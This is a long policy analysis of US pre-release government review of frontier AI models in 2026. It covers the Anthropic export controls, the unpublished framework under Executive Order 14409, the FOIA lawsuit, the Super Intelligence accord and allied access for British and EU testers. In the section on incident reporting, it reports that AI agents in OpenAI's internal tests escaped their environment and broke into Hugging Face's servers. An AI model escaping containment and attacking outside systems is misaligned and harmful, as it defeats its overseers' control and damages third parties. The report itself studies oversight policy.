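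Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute, argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though he conceded that no single one created it. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI understood this when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. He worried that a president could use such a system to favour political allies or a company in which his family had invested. Conner also accepted that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

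Rozenshtein was more cautious. He called the directive a "kill switch" and treated a general licensing regime as a question the country still had to decide. He argued that if Washington wanted to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

The word "licensing" is correct in Anthropic's case, because from June 12 to June 30 the company needed a government licence to serve foreign users. The requirement came from export law and took effect after the launch, so it was not a general system of approval before release. But it is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that timing and scope rest "entirely" with the companies. That statement would be true only of dealings under the executive order.

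The description fits GPT-5.6 less well. OpenAI mentioned a request, not an order, and nothing public suggests that a launch on June 26 would have been illegal. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced a competitor to withdraw its best model within hours, so OpenAI had good reason to fear that the government could turn a request into an order. OpenAI's cooperation is consistent with Conner's argument but does not prove it, because the company also wanted to help shape the new framework and had its own reasons to be careful with a more capable model.

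Ball's prediction that the answer would always be no was too pessimistic, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available to the public within two weeks of the June 26 preview. His complaint about the missing standard was better founded. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before launch, yet had to withdraw the model three days after launch over a kind of weakness it had openly said would exist. Other developers could learn from this that advance testing offered little protection, but not what result would satisfy officials.

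The administration could point to how quickly it settled both cases. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that officials had worked to protect national security and American leadership "in just two weeks". His statement answers the charge that the government meant to block the models indefinitely, but it does not explain why Lutnick's findings justified a worldwide restriction or what another developer must do to avoid one.

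Most of these critics wanted the government to have some power over dangerous models. Anthropic itself supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that the process was set in law and grounded in technical facts. Conner proposed that Congress allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Ball preferred to have independent auditors, whom the government could license, check whether developers follow their own safety plans. Under his proposal the auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, and the government would have less reason to rule on each new release.

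## August to December 2026: an unpublished framework and the releases that followed

Critics of the June interventions had complained that developers had no written standard to meet. On August 3 a White House official said that such a standard, the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

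The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them and spoke to reporters anonymously.

### What outsiders know about the framework

The government has confirmed very little about the framework. A lawsuit forced ONCD to describe the document in October, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports ONCD's description of it as a seven-page Word file dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Axios' *Scoop* of August 4, which cites several people briefed on the meetings, gives the fullest account of the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 also reports a notable omission from it.

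| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The framework was finished by August 1 and is seven pages long | Official | White House official; ONCD's description |
| Participation is voluntary, and government access lasts up to 30 days | Official | Executive Order 14409 |
| It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks | Reported | Unnamed sources, Axios |
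| It limits employees' access and requires high-security storage and access logs | Reported | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Officials from several offices carry out the review | Reported | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Developers should submit versions close to public release | Reported, as encouragement at the meetings | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| It has no process for reporting incidents publicly | Reported | Unnamed sources, Axios |
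| Which developers take part, and with which models | Unknown | |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Unknown | |
| What happens after a worrying test result | Unknown | |

The order defines a covered model by a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. The framework's reported definition instead uses the terms "state of the art" and "national security risk", and Axios's sources said the framework does not clearly define either. What counts as state of the art changes as models improve, so a model might qualify in August while an equally strong one in December would not. "National security risk" could include help with biological weapons, which a cyber benchmark would not measure. The two definitions may work together, with the classified benchmark determining what counts as a cyber risk.

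The framework also reportedly disclaims any restriction on open models once their developers have released them. A company could therefore publish the weights of a model as capable as a covered one without giving the government early access. Published weights can't be recalled, so the exclusion leaves out the releases for which an early check would matter most. Before the deadline, Axios had reported, citing one source, that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted highly capable models covered whether open or closed. Both companies sell closed models that compete with open ones, so they had a commercial reason to want this.

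Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang advocates open models, sent staff to the August 4 meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, but this does not show that he obtained the exclusion of open models from the framework. That exclusion may not last, as The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on August 5 that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

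Axios writes that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, but doesn't specify whose. If the limit applies to the developer's staff, it would interrupt the internal use that normally begins well before a launch. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company announced it, and this rule might have forced many of them to stop for up to 30 days. Fewer people could then steal or misuse the model, but engineers would still need access to fix any problems the evaluators found. A limit on government staff would instead make it harder for agencies to use an unreleased model for purposes other than testing.

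The effects of high-security storage also depend on whose computers hold the model. A copy on government machines would let evaluators ask classified questions without the developer seeing them, which British testers could not do in 2023, but it would also create a second copy that could be stolen. If the model stays with the developer, the company may have to build a more secure facility, an expense that would be hardest on a small company.

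Access logs would record who used the model and when. They could help investigators trace a leak but could not prevent one. They could also show whether an agency had used the model for more than testing, but only if someone outside the agency read them, and nobody has reported who would.

With several offices involved in a review, no single agency would decide everything. A developer might also receive conflicting requests and find that nobody had the authority to settle them. If the offices tested one after another, each would have only part of the 30 days.

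The preference for near-final versions could spare evaluators the trouble they had with the early version of o1. However, a developer that waits until the model is nearly finished has less of its own work left to do while the government tests, so the testing window is more likely to delay the launch. Problems found that late are also harder to fix.

An episode in July drew attention to the missing process for incident reports. During internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This happened before release, inside the developer's own systems, so government access that begins with a near-final model could easily have come too late to prevent it. With a reporting rule, other developers would at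 least have learned what to guard against. OpenAI and two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts in August without such a rule.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. Companies sent back edits. Officials presented the final text at the August 4 meetings but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the invited companies were relying largely on memory, according to Axios. This makes rules about storage and logs harder to follow, because engineers need to look up the exact requirements.

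The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The Daily Signal's sources said the framework was kept private for national security reasons and because it would change as the technology developed. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes an unnamed White House official as saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require the framework to be published.

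National security is a good reason to keep some of this material secret. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. A published benchmark could also tempt developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. A published list of trusted partners would show attackers which networks might give them access to a powerful model.

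These arguments do not easily extend to the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing how a developer asks for a ruling, when the 30 days begin or how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the benchmark might need to stay classified but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Changes to the document do not justify secrecy either, since officials could publish each revision. The case for publishing the rules on secure storage is weaker, because a detailed description might help a thief.

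People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs criticized the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the rules were both secret and voluntary, in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, expected the arrangement to become more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

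In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on September 10, although officials had told companies in early August that they would hold a public event about it later that month.

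### Whether outsiders are worse off

Forlini's sources said the August 4 meetings included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". But Stan, citing Semafor, writes that the government generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations about the framework. Both accounts can be true if officials invited a few small companies and left out the rest.

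An excluded developer of open models loses little by not reading the text now, because it has no obligations under the framework as Axios describes it, though it could be caught unprepared if officials extend the framework. A small developer of closed models loses more, because its next model might qualify and it cannot prepare the storage and logs in advance or plan a launch around the review. Semafor reported that some companies might stay out of the process simply because they knew too little about it. Secrecy would then reduce the number of models the government sees.

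Organisations that want early access may lose the most. A security company whose competitor becomes a trusted partner cannot learn what the competitor did to qualify. Protect Democracy's complaint adds that independent and open-source programmers can see no way to apply, and that customers cannot find out whether their suppliers have privileged access. These harms do not depend on favouritism by officials, though the group fears that too. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) points to the administration's past treatment of companies that displeased it. The complaint contains no evidence that officials chose a particular partner for political reasons, but such evidence would be hard for outsiders to find while the list and the criteria stay secret.

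### The lawsuit and the October refusal

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over government accountability, requested the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act lets anyone ask for federal records but exempts several kinds from disclosure. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. On September 1 it sued ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that had issued the June directive against Anthropic's models.

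Protect Democracy also asked the court to order a faster search. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that ONCD had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and that no agency had produced any records. The memorandum argues that the information would lose its value within weeks, because Congress was about to decide whether to extend the legal protections on which Gold Eagle depends, California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and each new model went through the review under rules nobody could examine in time.

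In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms that companies accept when they join Gold Eagle, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the government's legal authority. The government then refused to release any of this material, although it had reached an agreement with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

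ONCD sent the refusal on October 30, along with an index describing each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny counts 30 records and 60 pages:

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | July 31 | 7 | National security; another statute; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order, with a discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
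| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. None of the records appears to set out terms for joining Gold Eagle.

The national-security exemption is hard to reconcile with the administration's position in August, because it applies only to properly classified information and the White House official had defended withholding unclassified material. The government may have classified all or part of the framework later. The exemption for privileged communications mainly protects internal advice and deliberation, so it fits a draft order better than a finished document that officials had already shown to companies. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

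The draft order is dated May 24, between the cancelled signing and the actual one, so ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel were discussing the government's authority in that interval. The government says this draft is the only record it found on the legal basis for the framework and Gold Eagle, which suggests that it wrote no separate analysis for the framework, or that its search did not cover any it wrote.

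### Partner lists and the autumn releases

The 28 messages are the best official evidence of how the framework works in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's description of ONCD's index, they are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The letter may be the one Lutnick sent Anthropic on June 26. The latest message is dated September 17, so the government was still clearing partners more than six weeks after it finished the framework.

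The government said it withheld the messages because the partner names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. This suggests that developers propose partners and officials approve them, which the reports on GPT-5.6 had left uncertain. It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that the company alone decides the scope of a release. Under the order, a developer could still ignore the government's answer, but "cleared" implies that officials did more than receive a list for information.

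The index does not publicly identify the models or developers, so readers cannot tell from it which launches went through the process. Four launches in September are obvious candidates. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026) covered the first, on September 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced a release to a limited set of organisations from September 3, with wider access "over the coming days". Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) covered the third, on September 22, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) describes a Google model announced on September 30 with restricted access at first. The table also includes 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini reports that Google said on July 21 it had given this model to the government before release.

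| Model | Government access | Partner stage | General availability | Days between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Before release | | | | Forlini |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | September 1 | | 9to5Mac |
| GPT-6 Astra | | Limited release from September 3 | Planned for the following days | | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | September 22 | | Reuters |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | Restricted access from September 30 | | | Business Today |

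Some steps may have happened without appearing in the table, and the table does not establish whether the order's 30-day window applied to those that do appear. Google gave the government early access before the framework existed, and that access could have lasted a day or a month. A limited release may not be a partner stage in the order's sense, because a developer may restrict access to manage demand as well as to help defenders. Astra's limited release may matter less than the restriction that remains after its wider release. OpenAI says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that the company plans to offer looser safeguards through Daybreak.

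### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October 2026, proposes two changes that would leave the order's structure in place. The first concerns the NSA's role. In the paper's interpretation, the order lets the agency's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes.

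It would therefore have the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres to assess the government's standards. These are non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services after an outside assessment.

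Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A water company could then see whether running an essential service was enough to qualify, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal. Officials could publish the criteria without revealing the classified benchmark or the list of partners.

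According to the proposal, an extra assessor takes time and money, but the cost is manageable because the centres already hold Defense Department contracts. Time may be the larger difficulty. If the assessors work within the 30 days, they and the agencies must share a period already short for repairing safeguards. If they work before or after it, developers wait longer. An assessor could avoid much of this problem by reviewing the benchmark once and checking only disputed cases afterwards.

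The centres are independent of AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical error in a benchmark, but less able to challenge the department over a decision it badly wanted to make. Publishing criteria would cost much less and require no new institution. It would not correct a model's wrong designation, but it would answer most complaints from organisations left off the partner lists.

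### The condition of the testing centre

CAISSI was poorly equipped to help. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic alone offered Project Glasswing's partners ten times as much in usage credits. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of its parent institute was still acting director.

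If all four models launched in September had been covered, and the government had received each one 30 days before its launch, it would have had all four at once on August 31. The NSA and other agencies could have shared the work, but CAISSI would have had to spread a small staff across several evaluations or leave some to others. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

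The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the halt, pending the new framework. The same article claims that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST had said only that the centre had completed that many. The Associated Press confirms that publication stopped and adds that Congress began asking why in August. In 2024 the public could read the results of a joint test within weeks of a launch, whereas a model could now go through a full government evaluation with no public record of it.

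Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. This resembles the earlier report that Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage the centre, though both rely on unnamed sources. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress an inconvenient finding. Supporters think that closeness to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen at once, and without published results outsiders would struggle to tell whether the findings had changed.

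### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI and attended the August meetings, did not sign.

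The accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) divides its commitments into four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
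- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

None of these gives the government a period of access before release, or trusted partners a place in the release sequence. Auditors under the accord check whether a company's controls work, not what a particular model can do, and they can do this before, during or after a launch. The accord's controls apply during training, an earlier stage than the order covers. If such controls had worked at OpenAI in July, they might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which no period of pre-release access was designed to do.

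Officials met the six companies on December 3 to set dates. CNA (2026), carrying a Reuters report, gives the milestones from a White House statement:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how the company will put its internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
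| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold the board committee's first review of compliance |

The auditors are thus due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for standards on auditing such controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They will therefore play a large part in writing the rules others use to judge them. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Outsiders can check whether companies meet the December dates, but a company that misses one faces no announced penalty.

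The accord suggests that its steps might become law "over time". A bipartisan bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would do this in part. Crowell & Moring lists internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation among the bill's main elements, none of which is a fixed period of government access before release. The bill would, however, change who oversees the developers. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, who wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than in the national-security agencies.

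## Where allied governments stand in the order of access

British officials had already tested several unreleased American models when Executive Order 14409 invited developers to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The order does not define that phrase, so it does not settle when allied governments get access. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could count as a trusted partner and wait for the American agencies to finish, or it could arrange with a developer to test alongside them. Between June and October 2026, the US government moved towards making UK AISI wait, then partly reversed course.

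### Britain's view of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Britain was near the front of the order of access. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and judged it "a step up over previous frontier models" in cyber security.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes a second test in May. UK AISI ran a newer version of Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. The model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The Star mentions a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, which is probably the same exercise as The Last Ones.

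UK AISI also measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own. It found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than the eight-month doubling time it had estimated in November 2025. These figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because the institute limited each model to 2.5 million tokens for this measurement but allowed up to 100 million in other experiments.

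British ministers therefore had an independent assessment of a model that most British companies could not use. Some of this knowledge could reach other allies. On May 25 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. Australia could receive a warning through this agreement, but it could not run the model against its own networks.

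### Nationality as a condition of access

The Commerce Department's export-control directive of June 12 did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. It shut British users out of Fable 5 even though UK AISI had helped test its safeguards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel for the department to treat access to a model as an export.

After Commerce partly relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 on June 26, a British engineer at an approved American organisation could use the model again, but an engineer at a British company in Project Glasswing had to wait.

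OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, which began the same day, also went only to American organisations, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office had asked for the limit. The public launch came 13 days after the preview began, so allied defenders did not wait long, but under OpenAI's original plan a German bank would have received the model on the same day as an American one.

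Foreign reactions were cautious. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who wanted strategic partners included so that countries could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, said governments were willing to work with American suppliers where they could and to "build around what we can't".

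### The September request and the October reversal

On September 1 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

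Politico reported a possible cause on September 24: ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

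The senior official said that letting the American government review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety* (Koopman, 2026) in the London newspaper City AM. Any such policy was fairly new. The American and British institutes jointly tested two models in 2024, and both worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. CyberScoop reports that the companies gave researchers from both governments access to models, filters and training data.

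News organisations also differed on the purpose. Koopman and Stan write that Washington wanted to make American systems secure before allies received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says the aim was to make sure the American-made models themselves were secure. A government can test a model in a few weeks, but repairing its own networks could take many months, so how long Britain waits would depend heavily on which account is right.

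Neither company publicly confirmed that it had agreed to the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had written that it was working with the US government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The British government avoided criticising Washington, replying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. It said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone".

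On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that Britain had worked with Washington to "retain access" for UK AISI to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how durable this was, Narayan said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported.

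The reversal allows developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to share models with UK AISI without defying the White House, but it does not require them to.

### Which models Britain received

The British government keeps most of its pre-release access to models private, so a complete list is impossible. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

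September is better documented because UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about it to the chair of a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes the letter.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, US organisations only | No; nobody outside the United States did | De Zoete's letter, ITPro |
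| GPT-6 Astra | From September 3, in stages | Yes | De Zoete's letter, ITPro; Cabinet Office, ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Unconfirmed | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Unconfirmed | ITPro |

ITPro counted the September 22 launches as the second time Anthropic had refused the institute, but it based this on Politico's report of the general request and had no confirmation from either company.

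Anthropic and OpenAI treated UK AISI differently within the same week, but their models also differed. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners, while OpenAI was preparing Astra for general sale. Anthropic also had more to lose by displeasing the US government, because the Commerce Department had reserved the right to reimpose its June controls.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in early September that the institute had tested Astra "only last week" and before public release. The testing therefore took place, or at least ended, close to the start of the rollout on September 3, which may have left OpenAI little time to act on the results.

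### The European Commission's powers

Unlike Britain, which relies on developers' goodwill, the European Union can require access by law. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that govern general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can then require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and can impose fines.

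In practice, the European Commission can insist on testing a model only once the developer has offered it in the Union. This is because the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The Commission receives some information sooner. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has passed it if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This notice can come months before launch. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also report on a new model's risks by about the time it goes on sale. Officials may therefore know that a powerful model is coming and read its developer's account of it, but they have no right to try it before release.

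American restrictions can weaken even the European Commission's power to inspect a model after it reaches the market. If a developer offers a model only to organisations in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, it has probably not placed the model on the European market, in which case the Commission could not inspect it. An attacker who stole the model or gained access to a partner's account could still use it against European networks.

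To use the models for defense, the Commission has to ask for access like anyone else. On July 1 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that it had GPT-5.5-Cyber and hoped to obtain Mythos through Project Glasswing. The EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, had reportedly joined Glasswing in June, but the export controls may have interrupted its access, or its membership may not have covered the Commission.

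### Testing in turn or at the same time

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for the defenders who look for flaws. UK AISI is a government body that evaluates models, and its findings also help British defenders. How reasonable it is to make UK AISI wait for access depends on which of these roles one considers.

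The case for making allies wait is strongest if early access is mainly a chance to repair national systems. A government that learns of a new danger will want to protect its own hospitals and power stations first, and each additional holder of an unreleased model could leak it or reveal the flaws it finds. But UK AISI has usually tested models that stayed on the developer's computers, so it had no copy of the weights to leak. Britain and the United States also use much of the same software, so when British testers report a flaw in a widely used operating system, American users benefit as soon as the supplier distributes a patch.

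A second team is valuable if the purpose is to find out what a model can do. UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the British team used attack methods that the Americans had not. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* argues that developers can protect their models while giving outside evaluators access, and warns against letting security concerns impede safety-critical work.

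Allies also have their own systems to protect. Narayan said that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were trying to patch them faster. A month's warning before release helps those officials more than a report received at the public launch.

Testing in turn has one technical advantage. If the Americans find a weakness and the developer repairs it, the British can attack the repaired version, whereas two teams working at once may both spend time finding the same fault. Simultaneous teams can avoid most of this duplication by sharing results every few days, but they would still demand more of the developer's engineers, who would have to answer two sets of questions while preparing a launch.

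The table below illustrates the difference in time with a hypothetical schedule. It continues the earlier example, in which the US government receives a model on March 21, 2027, and trusted partners have it for six weeks before the public. It assumes that Britain also wants 30 days.

| | In series | Britain tests during the partner stage | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US window | March 21 to April 20 | March 21 to April 20 | March 21 to April 20 |
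| British window | April 20 to May 20 | April 20 to May 20 | March 21 to April 20 |
| Trusted partners receive the model | May 20 | April 20 | April 20 |
| Public receives it | July 1 | June 1 | June 1 |
| Time between the end of British testing and public release | 42 days | 12 days | 42 days |

If two governments each test a model for a full 30 days, one after the other, partners and the public receive it 30 days later than they would after a single window. Each additional government would add another 30 days. With Japan and Australia included, testing would take 120 days, longer than the 90-day window in the draft that Trump declined to sign in May. If all four governments tested at the same time, testing would still take 30 days, provided that the developer could support four teams at once.

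In the middle column, UK AISI counts as one of the order's trusted partners. This arrangement would satisfy ONCD's request without delaying the launch, but the developer would have only 12 days to fix whatever UK AISI found, and partners would already be using the model. If the partner stage lasted only 13 days, as GPT-5.6's did, the public would receive the model before UK AISI was halfway through its testing. All three calendars would be consistent with Narayan's promise of access before release.

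## What a 30-day window does to the spread of capabilities

The calendars so far don't include attackers. Whether a 30-day government window hurts defenders depends mostly on how the capability spreads. A partner who gets a model 30 days later loses a month of protection if attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere on a date the American window doesn't affect, but loses nothing if attackers are also delayed by 30 days.

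### Differential access and the adaptation buffer

A new AI capability starts out expensive and soon becomes cheap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a model's performance as p = f(i), where p is performance and i is the money a developer spends on computing power to train the model. Over time, f rises because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer calculations. The same budget therefore buys a better model every year, and the same performance costs less. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

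The biggest spenders tend to reach each dangerous capability first, and others follow later with smaller budgets. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a "critical period". They suggest that governments use it to share information with the leading developers and to require those developers to assess what will happen once the capability spreads. They also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model is little help to defenders.

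In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She argues that trying to keep a fixed level of capability from attackers forever would fail, because more and more people can afford to reach it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that adversaries can match frontier models within months.

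Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delay the spread of a capability, or recognise earlier that it is coming. Government testing can provide earlier warning even if it does not delay the spread. Many of the preparations she has in mind, such as training the operators of essential services or planning how to recover from a large attack, don't require the new model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar academic case. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage.

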